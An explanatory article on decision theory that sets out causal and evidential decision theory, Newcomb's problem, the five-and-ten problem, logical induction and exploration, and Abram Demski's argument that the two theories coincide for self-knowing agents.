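# Updateless reasoning, bargaining, cooperative oracles and predictable exploration as alternatives to counterfactuals in decision theory

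## Decision problems, counterfactuals and the proposal to do without them

Decision theory studies how an agent, such as a person, a company or a computer program, should choose when it is unsure what its options will lead to. The agent assigns each possible outcome of an option a probability, which is how likely it thinks the outcome is, and a utility, which measures how much it wants the outcome. The option's expected utility is found by multiplying each outcome's probability by its utility and adding up the results. The standard advice is to choose the option with the highest expected utility.

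To score an option, an agent has to know what would happen if it took that option, even though it will take only one. A counterfactual is a claim about what would happen if the agent took an action, including one it does not take. Philosophers have disagreed for more than fifty years about how to work counterfactuals out, and they test their theories on small artificial problems where the theories give different answers. In 2017 Abram Demski, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, California, argued that the dispute matters little for an agent that knows itself well. He held that such an agent can use only one kind of counterfactual and that this kind does badly on the best-known problems, so good results have to come from something other than the choice of counterfactual.

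### Newcomb's problem

The most famous of these is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces two boxes, a clear one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one. The agent may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice. The opaque box holds $1,000,000 if the forecast was one-boxing and nothing if it was two-boxing. The agent knows all of this.

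| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In either column, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more. Yet most people who take one box leave with $1,000,000, and most who take both leave with $1,000.

Two theories turn these two observations into formulas. Under causal decision theory (CDT), the agent chooses the action whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives several versions, and the simplest comes from David Lewis. The agent lists the ways K that the world might be, so far as its action has no influence on them, and weighs each by its plain probability:

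EU(a) = Σ P(K) · U(a and K)

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), the agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility conditional on taking it:

EU(a) = Σ P(K | a) · U(a and K)

The formulas differ in one term. P(K | a) is the probability of K among the cases where the agent does a, defined as P(K and a) / P(a).

Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. For the CDT calculation, let x be the agent's probability that the million is in the box. The prediction was made in the past, so x is the same whatever the agent does now. One-boxing has an expected value of 1,000,000x dollars and two-boxing 1,000,000x + 1,000, so two-boxing is better by $1,000 for every value of x. For EDT, the choice is evidence about the prediction. Given one-boxing, the million is there with probability 0.99, so the expected value is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Given two-boxing, it is there with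 probability 0.01, so the expected value is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. Under EDT, one-boxing is better whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%.

Defenders of CDT answer the complaint that its followers end up poor by saying that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality, and that one-boxing is irrational even though one-boxers prosper. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a causal decision theorist can also grant that a rational person who sees the problem coming should cultivate a disposition to one-box, while holding that the act of one-boxing is a mistake. This is a large concession, because the causal decision theorist then agrees with one-boxers about what sort of chooser to be beforehand, and disagrees only about what to do once the boxes are on the table.

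EDT has problems too. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes a program that plays the stock market and sees a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher, who can predict the program perfectly, finds out whether the scandal is real. The researcher then sends a letter asking for $100 million in exactly two cases: there is no scandal and the program would pay, or there is a scandal and the program would refuse. Once the letter arrives, paying is a sign that there is no scandal and the loss is $100 million, whereas refusing is a sign of a scandal and a loss of $150 million. So an EDT agent pays, even though paying has no effect on the scandal. Lewis called this sort of behaviour "an irrational policy of managing the news". A CDT agent refuses. A program disposed to pay gets the letter in the 99.6% of cases where there is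 no scandal, so its expected loss is $100.2 million, compared with $600,000 for a program disposed to refuse.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players who cannot communicate each decide whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one cooperates, that player gets −1 and the defector gets 2.

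The players may also randomize. A mixed strategy is a choice of probabilities over actions, from which the player then draws the action. If the first player cooperates with probability p and the second with probability q, their expected utilities are

first player: 2q − p
second player: 2p − q

The first player controls only p, and raising p lowers the first player's own utility, so the best p is zero whatever q is. The second player is in the same position, so both defect and each get 0 when they could each have had 1.

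In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein consider two players that are identical deterministic programs and know it. The paper's payoffs are the ones above with 1 added to each, which doesn't change anyone's best choice. The CDT calculation holds fixed the probability q that the other program cooperates, so cooperating yields 2q − 1, defecting yields 2q, and the agent defects. In the EDT calculation, the copy's action always matches the agent's, so cooperating yields 1, defecting yields 0, and the agent cooperates. If the other player does the same thing as the agent only 90% of the time and the opposite otherwise, EDT's values are 0.8 for cooperating and 0.2 for defecting. EDT favors cooperating whenever the actions match more than 75% of the time.

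This is Newcomb's problem with the twin's action in place of the predictor's forecast. Both are Newcomb-like problems, meaning that the outcome depends on a prediction or copy of the agent's choice, so CDT and EDT can disagree.

### Suppositions that contradict logic

In the copy case, the causal calculation also includes an impossible situation. The agent compares its two actions while holding the other program's action fixed, so in one of the two cases identical programs produce different outputs.

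For a program, the oddity arises even without a second player. A deterministic program in a given situation has exactly one output. If it can read its own source code and reason well enough, it can work out what that output is. Asking what would happen if it did something else means supposing that it gives an output it does not give, which is as impossible as an odd number having an even square. A conditional that starts from such a supposition is called a logical counterfactual, or counterpossible.

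People can reason easily about some counterfactuals with logically impossible premises. Soares and Fallenstein point out that one can describe how internet cryptography would fail if P equalled NP (if every problem whose solutions are easy to check were also easy to solve), and the description would still seem sound after a proof that P and NP differ. In formal logic, however, anything follows from a contradiction (the principle of explosion), so "if this program outputs X, then the moon is cheese" is a theorem for every X that the program provably does not output.

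One of their small examples shows the problem. The possible actions are High, Med and Low, worth 3, 2 and 1, and the program under study always outputs Low. A procedure tries to find the program's best action by searching for proofs of the form "if the program outputs this action, the result is 3", and it tries Med before High. Since the program provably never outputs Med, the search finds such a proof for Med, and the procedure picks Med as the way to get 3, even though Med is worth 2.

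Both standard theories have this problem. In EDT, an action the agent is certain not to take has P(a) = 0, so the fraction P(K and a) / P(a) becomes 0/0, which is undefined. In CDT the sum can still have a value, because the agent works from a diagram of causes and effects, cuts the arrows leading into its own action, and sets the action directly. But someone first has to draw a diagram that shows the agent's action as a single point, even though an accurate description of the machine would be in terms of transistors. Cutting the arrows also ignores logical ties, such as the one between two copies of an agent.

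No real machine is certain of its behaviour, since hardware can fail. This uncertainty removes the 0/0 but still leaves the agent with bad counterfactuals. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) imagine an agent that almost always turns left and would turn right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. Conditional on turning right, it is broken, and many bad things follow. If the agent always turns left for that reason, its reasoning is faulty even though the probabilities are well defined.

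### The five-and-ten problem

A very simple problem shows most clearly how badly this can go. An agent may take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it wants only money. If it is sure that it will not take the $10, it can believe anything about what would happen if it did, including that the bill would turn out to be worthless. An agent with that belief takes the $5, and nothing ever happens to prove the belief wrong.

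Demski and Garrabrant write this as two short programs, a universe and an agent. The universe returns the amount the agent takes. The agent spends a long time searching for a proof that taking the $5 yields x and taking the $10 yields y, with x larger than y. If it finds one, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. Given enough time, the search always succeeds, though one would expect it to fail.

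The reason is Löb's theorem. If a formal system can prove "if P is provable in this system, then P is true", then it can prove P. In symbols, with □ for "is provable", this is □(□P → P) → □P.

Let P be the sentence "if the agent takes the $5 it gets 5, and if it takes the $10 it gets 0". Suppose P has a proof. The agent's search will find it, and since 5 is more than 0, the agent will take the $5. The first half of P is then true because the agent gets 5, and the second half is true because the agent does not take the $10 and a false condition implies everything. So a proof of P would make P true. The agent can prove this too, so by Löb's theorem P has a proof, and the agent finds it and takes the $5. More thinking time does not help, because it lets the agent find the proof. Trying the shortest proofs first avoids the problem here, but Demski and Garrabrant note that misleading proofs can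 be short too, and that the search finds them first once the universe's program becomes hard enough to analyse.

Replacing proofs with probabilities changes the mechanism but not the result. The natural agent to test is one that uses a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it runs longer. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) models it as a market. Each statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%. A slow process settles the bets by proving theorems one after another. The defining condition is, roughly, that no trading strategy that a computer can run in a reasonable time (polynomial time) can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. This condition has several consequences. The probabilities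 become logically consistent in the limit. The inductor learns patterns long before it can prove them, and assigns a probability of about 10% to a distant digit of π being a 7. It also comes to hold accurate beliefs about its own beliefs, which makes it a convenient model of an agent that knows itself. It is impractical as software because it wastes computing power and has poor guarantees on how fast it improves.

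*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) puts such a market inside the five-and-ten problem. Utility is the money divided by ten, so the $5 is worth 0.5 and the $10 is worth 1. The agent takes the $5 if the market's expected utility is higher conditional on taking the $5 than on taking the $10, and takes the $10 otherwise. Suppose one trader starts with most of the market's wealth. It spends that wealth on conditional bets, which are void if their condition fails, and pushes the expectations to about 0.5 for the $5 and about 0 for the $10. The agent then takes the $5. The trader loses nothing, because its bets about the $5 were accurate and its absurd bets about the $10 are void, so it can do the same in every later round.

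Exploration breaks the cycle by having the agent take each action with some small probability, so that it always has defined beliefs about the action's effects and a chance to correct them. In Garrabrant's version, the agent applies two rules before comparing the actions. If the market's probability that the agent will take the $5 drops below a small number ε, say 1%, the agent takes the $5; if the probability for the $10 drops below ε, it takes the $10. Suppose the rich trader pushes the market's probability for the $5 close to 1. The probability for the $10 then falls below 1%, so the agent takes the $10 and receives a utility of 1. Bets conditional on the $10 are now settled, and the trader that priced them near zero has to pay. The same thing happens whenever the probability for the $10 falls below 1% again. The agent therefore keeps taking the $10 in roughly one round out of a hundred,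 and the trader keeps paying until it can no longer afford to hold the price down. From then on, the agent takes the $10 in all but about a fraction ε of the rounds.

Exploration requires the agent to actually act. When a reader asked whether forcing the market to keep some probability on each action would be enough, Sam Eisenstat replied in the comments under Garrabrant's post that it would not, because a trader loses nothing on a void bet. Eisenstat also observed that this example can be solved without exploration by making the market respect simple logical consequences of what it has already proved. That works because the payoff of each bill is easy to prove. Exploration is for problems where the agent cannot find such a proof and can only generalize from experience.

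Random exploration makes the agent keep taking occasional bad actions, any of which could be disastrous. It also teaches the agent only the consequences of actions that nobody predicted, including the agent itself, since an agent that could tell when it was about to explore might treat what it learned as a special case and ignore it. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an applicant for a job as a security guard, whose interviewer is an excellent judge of character. Stealing as a rare random experiment might pay well, because the interviewer could not have foreseen it, but a settled habit of stealing would lose the applicant the job. An agent that learns from its random thefts therefore learns the wrong thing about being a thief. The same problem accounts for the whole difficulty of Newcomb's problem and of playing against a copy of oneself.

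### Demski's proposal

By mid-2017 Demski had begun to doubt that decision theory needs causality at all. In the introduction to *CDT=EDT?*, the series of posts that came out of those doubts, he recalls finding reasons to reject every argument that had once persuaded him of CDT. He also found that EDT did not always do what people said it did in problems like Newcomb's. He proposed doing without counterfactuals at the end of *Mixed-Strategy Ratifiability Implies CDT=EDT*, a post he wrote for an online research forum in autumn 2017. GreaterWrong (2017), which mirrors LessWrong, dates one copy to 15 November. A choice is ratifiable if it still looks best once the agent knows it is making it. The post proves that CDT and EDT allow the same choices for an agent that knows its own mixed strategy.

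Demski drew from this what he called a more radical point, that "there is basically one notion of counterfactual available". Both theories arrive at it given enough introspection, and an agent using it tends to take both boxes when the predictor is imperfect and to defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Demski concluded that counterfactual reasoning is the wrong tool for these cases, rather than that the agent's choices are right. He described them as "problems to solve with updateless reasoning, bargaining, cooperative oracles, predictable exploration, and so on".

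In updateless reasoning, the agent chooses the policy that looks best from an earlier state of belief, and follows it whatever it learns later. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each thing the agent might observe or come to believe. In bargaining, parties who want different things, or who disagree about what is fair, look for an agreement that leaves none of them open to exploitation. A cooperative oracle is a device that answers the players' questions about one another's programs, even though those programs consult the same device. Its answers lead the players to an outcome that, among those their strategies allow, none of them could improve on without making another worse off. Predictable exploration is exploration that other agents can foresee, so the agent learns what happens when they expect it to act in a certain way.

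The post leaves this list open-ended and doesn't argue that the tools work. It argues only the negative case, and Demski claimed little novelty even for that. He wrote that philosophers already know CDT and EDT agree for ideally introspective agents, but keep the theories separate because an account of rationality should also cover agents whose introspection fails. He replied that, given years of positive results on self-knowledge, including logical induction, he did not expect advanced AI systems to face any fundamental barrier to introspection.

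Demski soon doubted the result himself. In a note at the top of *Mixed-Strategy Ratifiability Implies CDT=EDT*, he reports that a discussion with Benja Fallenstein had left him "much less optimistic about the general thrust of this". They had discussed XOR Blackmail, a problem with the same structure as the letter about the scandal. The proof's framework cannot express this problem. Under the intuitive notion of cause, paying has no effect on the scandal, but that notion differs from anything an EDT agent could learn by experiment. Demski wrote that he had no idea where the notion came from or whether to trust it.

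## Newcomb's problem for an agent that knows its own choice

Demski's claim that "there is basically one notion of counterfactual available" rests on a short theorem about Bayes nets, which are diagrams of cause and effect with probabilities attached. Each uncertain quantity is a point in the diagram, and arrows run to it from its direct causes, called its parents. Demski thought many informal comparisons of CDT and EDT were unfair because people gave the CDT agent a diagram and the EDT agent a set of probabilities, without checking that the two could describe the same situation. He gave both agents the same net, so they differ only in that the CDT agent cuts the arrows leading into its action.

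If the agent can observe every parent of its action, removing the arrows into the action makes no difference, because the agent learns nothing new about the parents from the action. CDT and EDT can therefore differ only when something the agent cannot observe influences its choice. In Newcomb's problem, this hidden influence is the program or disposition that produces the choice, and the predictor studied that same program or disposition. Demski's theorem is about an agent that knows what this disposition will lead it to do.

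### The theorem and its proof

Let D be the agent's decision, meaning the mixed strategy it settles on, and let A be the action it then draws at random. Demski makes three assumptions:

- Every action has a probability of at least ε, a small positive number, so expectations conditional on any action exist.
- When the agent evaluates its actions, it already knows which mixed strategy it is using.
- D is the only parent of A. Nothing except the strategy influences which action comes up, so the agent can trust its dice.

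A mixed strategy is called consistent if, for an agent that knows it is using the strategy, every action with more than the minimum probability ε has the highest expected utility. Theorem 1 is that CDT and EDT have the same consistent strategies.

To prove it, let K again be a way the world might be, so far as the action has no influence on it. For a strategy d, Bayes' rule gives

P(K | a and d) = P(a | K and d) · P(K | d) / P(a | d)

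Because D is the only parent of A, K can affect the action only by way of D. Once d is fixed, K makes no difference to the draw, so P(a | K and d) equals P(a | d). These two terms cancel, and the exploration assumption ensures that neither is zero. What remains is

P(K | a and d) = P(K | d)

The agent is certain of d, so its present probabilities already take d into account, and the equation becomes P(K | a) = P(K). The formulas for EDT and CDT differ only in that EDT uses P(K | a) where CDT uses P(K), so every action has the same expected utility under both theories, and the same strategies are consistent. In statistical terms, D screens off the action from its hidden causes. For example, an agent that knows it will decide by coin toss learns nothing about the predictor from how the coin lands.

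The agent in this proof chooses a strategy but evaluates single actions. If it compared whole strategies, the theorem would fail, because D has hidden causes and the two theories could value strategies differently. Demski replied that an agent certain of its strategy cannot condition on any other, because it gives all others probability zero. He added in a footnote that this reasoning was "much too fast". The caution is warranted, because the payoff in Newcomb's problem depends on the agent's strategy.

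### Newcomb's problem with a known strategy

Suppose the predictor can work out the agent's mixed strategy but cannot foresee the random draw. The predictor puts the million in the opaque box with probability q, where q is the agent's own probability of one-boxing. The agent knows q, so its expected payoffs in dollars are

one-boxing: 1,000,000q
two-boxing: 1,000,000q + 1,000

Both theories give these figures. At q = 0.5, for example, one-boxing is worth $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000, so the strategy is inconsistent: the agent gives half its probability to the worse action. The same is true of every q above ε, and only q = ε is left. Averaged over the draw, the agent expects

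q · 1,000,000q + (1 − q) · (1,000,000q + 1,000) = 1,000 + 999,000q

With ε = 0.01, this comes to $10,990. An agent with q = 1 would receive $1,000,000, and one that one-boxed as often as exploration allows would expect $990,010. Each additional percentage point of one-boxing is worth $9,990. The agent can calculate this but cannot act on it, because it compares actions while holding q at its known value.

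The Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy has the same result if the copies draw separate random numbers. An agent that cooperates with a known probability p expects its copy to cooperate with probability p, whatever its own draw is. Defecting is therefore better by 1 under both theories, and p falls to ε. Each copy then gets an average payoff of 0.01, when it could have had nearly 1.

### Weaker assumptions about self-knowledge

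Demski argued that assuming an agent knows its own strategy is a weaker assumption than it appears. An agent might read its source code, know from experience how it behaves, or use a decision rule that searches for a strategy consistent with being known. He also gave two less formal arguments that relax the assumptions.

One result covers an agent that knows its own strategy only approximately. The agent picks its strategy by a continuous rule, so small changes in its beliefs cause only small changes in the strategy. The rule must agree with maximizing expected utility whenever one action is clearly better. The agent rules out every strategy that gives some action a probability differing from the true one by more than a factor of about 1 + ε. The remaining strategies are so similar that its action is at most weak evidence about which one it is using. As ε shrinks, so does the gap between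 the expected utilities under CDT and EDT. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, any continuous map from the set of mixed strategies to itself leaves at least one point fixed, so each agent has a strategy it would still choose after learning that it was using it. The theorem does not guarantee that the CDT agent and the EDT agent arrive at similar strategies.

In Newcomb's problem, this works only if the agent's self-knowledge is quite precise. Suppose the agent thinks its probability q of one-boxing is equally likely to be 0.48 or 0.52. One-boxing is then slight evidence for 0.52, so the million is more probable by 0.0016 given one-boxing than given two-boxing. That difference is worth $1,600, which exceeds the $1,000 in the clear box, so an EDT agent one-boxes. If the two possibilities are 0.49 and 0.51, the difference is worth only $400 and the agent two-boxes.

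The other argument answers the objection that assuming trustworthy dice covertly brings causal reasoning into EDT. Demski first replied that an agent whose "random" choices had some hidden influence could not run proper experiments, and so would learn the wrong causal diagram. He did not find this very convincing, because an agent ultimately just takes an action, and not every agent is built to choose probabilities first. So he defined D as the agent's own estimate of how likely it is to take each action, and assumed that the agent's beliefs fully determine its action.

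Mixed strategies can then arise without a source of randomness. Suppose Alice plays rock-paper-scissors against Bob, who predicts her fairly well. If she notices that she is about to play rock, she expects Bob to play paper and switches to scissors, which gives her a reason to switch again. She keeps switching until she has to move, and her beliefs never settle on one move. Her self-knowledge has to be approximate, because with perfect self-knowledge she might never stop. Her estimate also has to depend continuously on its causes, because near a sudden jump even a little uncertainty could hide a strong correlation.

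### Ratifiability and the tickle defence

Philosophers had worked out most of this by the 1980s. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, credits Richard Jeffrey, the founder of modern EDT, with introducing ratifiability in the second edition of *The Logic of Decision*. An act is ratifiable if no alternative has higher expected value by the probabilities the agent would have after deciding on that act. Only two-boxing passes this test. An agent that has decided to one-box is nearly sure that the million is there, and by those probabilities taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more. Jeffrey wanted EDT to agree with causal decision theory on problems like this, though according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy he later conceded that ratification does not make the two theories agree in every case.

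Ellery Eells reached the same answer with the tickle defence. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, explains it by imagining an agent that feels a tickle in its left little finger exactly when the million is in the box. Once the agent has checked for the tickle, it learns nothing more about the money from its choice. Real agents have no such tickle, but Eells argued that rational agents have a substitute, called a metatickle, in the knowledge of their own beliefs and desires. Whatever the predictor relies on can influence a rational choice only through those beliefs and desires, so an agent that knows them already has the information its choice would give.

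Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, puts the argument in symbols. Let C be the common cause of the choice and the prediction, and T the metatickle. Eells's premise is

P(A | T and C) = P(A | T and not C)

An agent certain of T can leave it out, which gives P(A | C) = P(A | not C). Independence is symmetric, so P(C | A) = P(C | not A), and the choice is no longer evidence about the prediction. This is Demski's proof with T in place of D, and he called his proofs versions of the tickle defence. His version requires less, because the agent needs to know only what it will do, not why.

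Neither proof explains how an agent would come to know its choice by thinking. Brian Skyrms modelled deliberation as gradual, with the agent becoming more confident that it will take whichever action currently has the higher expected utility. As the agent grows surer of its choice, the evidential link between choice and prediction weakens. According to Huttegger, this model often fails to reach two-boxing. An undecided EDT agent sees a strong link, so it leans toward one box. As it becomes nearly certain of one-boxing, the link weakens until the million is only 0.001 more probable given one-boxing. The two actions then have equal expected utility, and deliberation stops with the agent still slightly unsure of its choice.

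Huttegger solves this by letting the evidential link keep weakening even when the actions are tied, arguing that the agent can still learn about its own motives. Once the link weakens slightly more, the agent favors two-boxing, and from almost any starting point it becomes certain that it will two-box. An agent can therefore reach the self-knowledge that Demski assumes, at least in Newcomb's problem.

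Causal decision theorists have their own reason to want ratifiability. Andy Egan imagined an assassin who is deciding whether to shoot and knows that shooting would indicate a brain lesion that spoils the aim. A CDT agent that ignores what its decision reveals may shoot and miss. James Joyce answered with a principle of "Full Information". As quoted in *Making equilibrium CDT into FDT in one+ easy step*, it requires agents to act only on assessments that use all the freely available evidence relevant to what their acts are likely to cause. The agent's own leaning toward an action is such evidence. Demski could therefore say that a causal decision theorist who rejects his self-knowledge assumption also gives up the standard repair for cases like Egan's.

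A ratifiable choice can still be terrible. Wolfgang Schwarz describes an example from Skyrms in which an agent can open one of two boxes, or open neither and receive one cent. Opening either box is sure to bring at least a dollar, but neither choice of box is ratifiable. If the predictor foresaw that the agent would open neither, both boxes are empty, so an agent that has decided to open neither has no reason to change its mind. The one-cent option is therefore the only ratifiable one. Theorem 1 shows only that CDT and EDT approve the same strategies, not that any of those strategies is good.

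### Programs that learn from rewards

Programs with no decision theory built into them can end up two-boxing too. In reinforcement learning, a program learns from numerical rewards by trial and error. A value-based learner estimates the reward each action brings, usually takes the action with the highest estimate, and sometimes tries another. The reward normally depends on the situation and the action. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) also let the reward depend directly on the learner's policy, which is the probability with which it takes each action.

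Their version of Newcomb's problem closely resembles the example with the known strategy. If the learner one-boxes with probability q, one-boxing pays 10 with probability q and nothing otherwise, while two-boxing pays 15 with probability q and 5 otherwise. Always one-boxing therefore earns 10 a round, and always two-boxing earns 5.

Bell and colleagues proved that if such a learner's policy converges, it converges to a ratifiable policy, in which every action the learner still takes is the best available given that policy. The theorem requires that the learner become greedy over time, almost always choosing actions with the highest estimates, and that its estimates become accurate if the policy converges. The policy can't converge to a mixture that includes an inferior action, because accurate estimates would lead the learner to drop that action. In their Newcomb's problem, only constant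 two-boxing is ratifiable, and a learner that converges to it earns half of what it could.

Exploration is part of the reason the learner two-boxes. If it doesn't explore forever, its estimates need to be accurate only for the actions it keeps taking, so it can settle on any policy of always taking the same action, including one-boxing. A learner that always one-boxes never finds out that taking both boxes would yield 5 more. Exploration helped the agent in the five-and-ten problem, but here it hurts, because the learner earns more if it never makes this discovery.

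A self-driving car is a practical example. If the car chooses at random each day whether to drive carefully or aggressively, other drivers cannot tell which it has chosen, and the car may learn that careful driving prevents accidents and adds little travel time. Once many such cars are on the road and people know they are timid, drivers cut them off, so journeys take longer and some of the safety benefit disappears.

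The theorem does not guarantee that a learner's policy settles. A ratifiable policy exists whenever the environment responds continuously to the learner's policy, but learning can still move the learner away from it. Bell and colleagues built a problem with three actions in which the only ratifiable policy is to take each action a third of the time, and proved that a common type of learner almost surely never settles on any policy. Other researchers have shown that learners that assign values to whole policies find the best policy among those they consider.

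Another limit is that Newcomb's problem becomes an ordinary learning problem, in which one-boxing pays more, if the predictor forecasts the action itself with a fixed accuracy and the learner cannot hide its randomization. Bell and colleagues consider their version more realistic for AI, because a program can act pseudo-randomly while anyone with its source code can work out the probabilities. But a program computes pseudo-random numbers from a starting value, so a predictor that also knows this value can compute the draw.

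### Predictors that foresee the random draw

Such a predictor violates Demski's third assumption, because the draw is correlated with something besides the strategy. His discussion treats this as an extreme case that arises with perfect predictors, but with Newcomb's payoffs even a small correlation makes EDT and CDT agents choose differently. Suppose the predictor foresees the actual draw with probability r and otherwise fills the box with probability q as before. The million is then more probable by r given one-boxing than given two-boxing, which is worth 1,000,000r dollars. An EDT agent therefore one-boxes when r exceeds 0.001, while a CDT agent that regards the prediction as already fixed still two-boxes.

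Philosophers usually study this kind of failure in Death in Damascus, a problem that Allan Gibbard and William Harper published in 1978. A man in Damascus knows that Death will come for him at midnight. He can stay or flee to Aleppo, and he survives if Death goes to the other city. Death, who predicts well, has already chosen the city where he expects the man to be. If the man decides to stay, he has reason to think that Death will be in Damascus and that he should flee. If he decides to flee, he has reason to think that Death will be in Aleppo and that he should stay, so neither choice is ratifiable.

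Tossing a coin helps if Death can foresee the man's strategy but not the coin. The man then has an even chance of living, and the strategy is both ratifiable and the best available. If Death can foresee the coin too, the man dies whatever he does. An EDT agent in his position expects to die, but a CDT agent that knows it is choosing at random with even odds treats Death's location as independent of the result, so it still expects to survive half the time.

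*Functional Decision Theory* (2017) bases an objection on this expectation. When fleeing has a small cost, Joyce's procedure leaves the agent 50.05% confident that it will stay and 49.95% confident that it will flee. These percentages fit a case where survival is worth 1,000 and the journey costs 1. Someone then offers the agent, at a price of 1, a truly random coin that Death cannot predict. The coin would raise the agent's real chance of survival from almost zero to one half, but the agent refuses it because, by its own calculation, it already has that chance.

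Demski used a repeated game to make a similar point. In matching pennies, the agent shows one side of a coin and the opponent tries to match or avoid it. Here the opponent sees the agent's move first, so the agent loses every game and gets 0, yet a CDT agent can go on expecting 1/2 from each move. Offered a sure 1/4 to sit out, it would decline and keep losing. Demski concluded that no one should be able to systematically correct an agent's counterfactuals using the agent's own record, and he later based a betting argument against CDT on this idea. The principle applies only to actions that the agent keeps taking, since the record contains nothing about the others.

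Demski proposed a "law of logical causality" to make CDT and EDT agree again in these cases. The law requires an agent to treat an event as an effect of its action if learning of the event would change the agent's probability for that action. Death's location then counts as an effect of the man's choice, and the contents of the box count as an effect of the choice between boxes, so a CDT agent facing a perfect predictor one-boxes. A gene that causes both cancer and a taste for smoking would still count as a cause, because an agent that knows its own decision learns nothing about that decision from the gene.

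A drawback of this rule is that it allows an effect to come before its cause. It also causes trouble in the Troll Bridge problem, where an agent would have to regard the consistency of arithmetic as an effect of its action. Demski described the structure as "far from watertight".

Death in Damascus is also a problem for Huttegger's account of deliberation. Khan gives survival a value of 10 and subtracts 1 for fleeing. The agent is initially 99% sure that Death will be in Aleppo if the agent flees, and 1% sure if the agent stays. On Huttegger's account these two probabilities have to converge, but he leaves open where they meet. In Khan's most natural version, they move equally and meet at 50%. Staying is then worth 5 and fleeing 4, so the agent becomes certain that it will stay. A causal deliberator of Joyce's kind instead settles on a mixed strategy of fleeing slightly less than half the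 time. The theories disagree again, even though the agent's choice is no longer evidence about where Death will be.

At the end of this deliberation, though, the agent is certain that it will stay in Damascus, yet it gives even odds that an almost infallible Death has gone to Aleppo. An agent with the self-knowledge that Demski requires would expect Death in Damascus. Khan's result is therefore a problem for this way of reaching agreement, but it does not refute Theorem 1.

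### Agents that do not know their own motives

David Lewis accepted that the tickle defence works for a fully rational agent, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. He objected that decision theory should also guide people who are only partly rational. Something besides their beliefs and desires may influence their choices, or they may be unable to tell how strong their desires are until they act. In that case their actions are still evidence about hidden causes, and EDT and CDT can disagree. Huttegger replied that we should compare the best version of each theory, in which the agent has access to the beliefs and desires that the theory takes as inputs. He conceded that EDT and CDT no longer agree when the predictor knows more about how the agent makes decisions than the agent does.

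Demski had earlier tried to build a clear case of this failure in *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, a post about robots that may or may not love smoking. He later called the example very contrived, because it worked only if the robots had no introspection at all.

When introspection does fail, causal reasoning is not always safer. In another of Demski's examples, a forgetful football fan cannot remember which team is his favourite. He knows that when he buys a team's merchandise on impulse, it is almost always the right team's, and that he would hate to own any other team's. He is now looking at mugs for several teams. Under EDT he should buy one, because whichever mug he picks is probably the right one. Under CDT he treats his favourite team as a hidden cause of his choice, so he ignores the useful evidence that his choice would give about which team it is. Each mug then seems more likely to be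 wrong than right, so he buys none.

### Problems that a Bayes net represents badly

Demski later conceded that his argument had depended on Bayes nets and on giving every action a positive probability. In *CDT=EDT=UDT* he tested both assumptions on a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. The small box holds $100 and the large one can hold $1,000. A perfect predictor first runs an exact simulation of the agent in which both boxes are full. If the simulated agent takes only the large box, the real agent also gets two full boxes. Otherwise the real agent's large box is empty. An agent disposed to one-box when it sees that the large box is full leaves with $1,000, and one disposed to two-box leaves with at most $100.

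Outside the simulation, only a one-boxer ever sees the large box full. The probability of two-boxing after seeing a full box is therefore zero, and exploration can't change this as long as the predictor foresees it. Demski's preferred way to explore was to forbid any action that the agent is too sure it will take. An agent with this rule would have to two-box here, whatever the payoffs, because it would be too sure of one-boxing.

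Another problem with Demski's Bayes net is that an agent that sees a full box conditions on the box being full. But the simulated agent has the same experience when there is no real box. An agent should be able to see a full box and still doubt that the box is full, and the net doesn't allow this.

He instead adopted an approach from Jessica Taylor, who had described decision problems as "memoryless cartesian environments". In these, an agent may face the same observation in several places that it can't tell apart, and its policy assigns the same action probabilities in all of them. An agent that sees a full box then allows that it may be in the simulation, where its choice determines what the real agent will find. With one rule for assigning probabilities to these places, a CDT agent can follow the policy that an agent using updateless decision theory (UDT) would choose in advance. An EDT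 agent can do so with a different rule.

After a reader, Wei Dai, objected, Demski acknowledged in corrections that the equals signs in that title were too strong. Another comment gives the example of an absent-minded driver who passes two identical exits and cannot remember whether he has already passed one. Leaving at the first exit is worth 1, leaving at the second is worth 0, and driving past both is worth 2, so the best policy is never to exit. But suppose the driver's policy is always to exit. He can then be sure that he is at the first exit. If he drives on now, he will follow his policy at the second exit and get 0, so he leaves at the first for 1. His bad policy is stable because he considers changing only one action at a time. The agent with a known q kept two-boxing for the same reason.

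Before the post, Demski had kept his account of counterfactuals simple and blamed every bad result on a lack of updateless reasoning, as if the two could be studied separately. The post led him to think this separation was very likely a mistake. According to a note at the top, he no longer endorses the direction the post recommends, though he stands by most of its specific observations.

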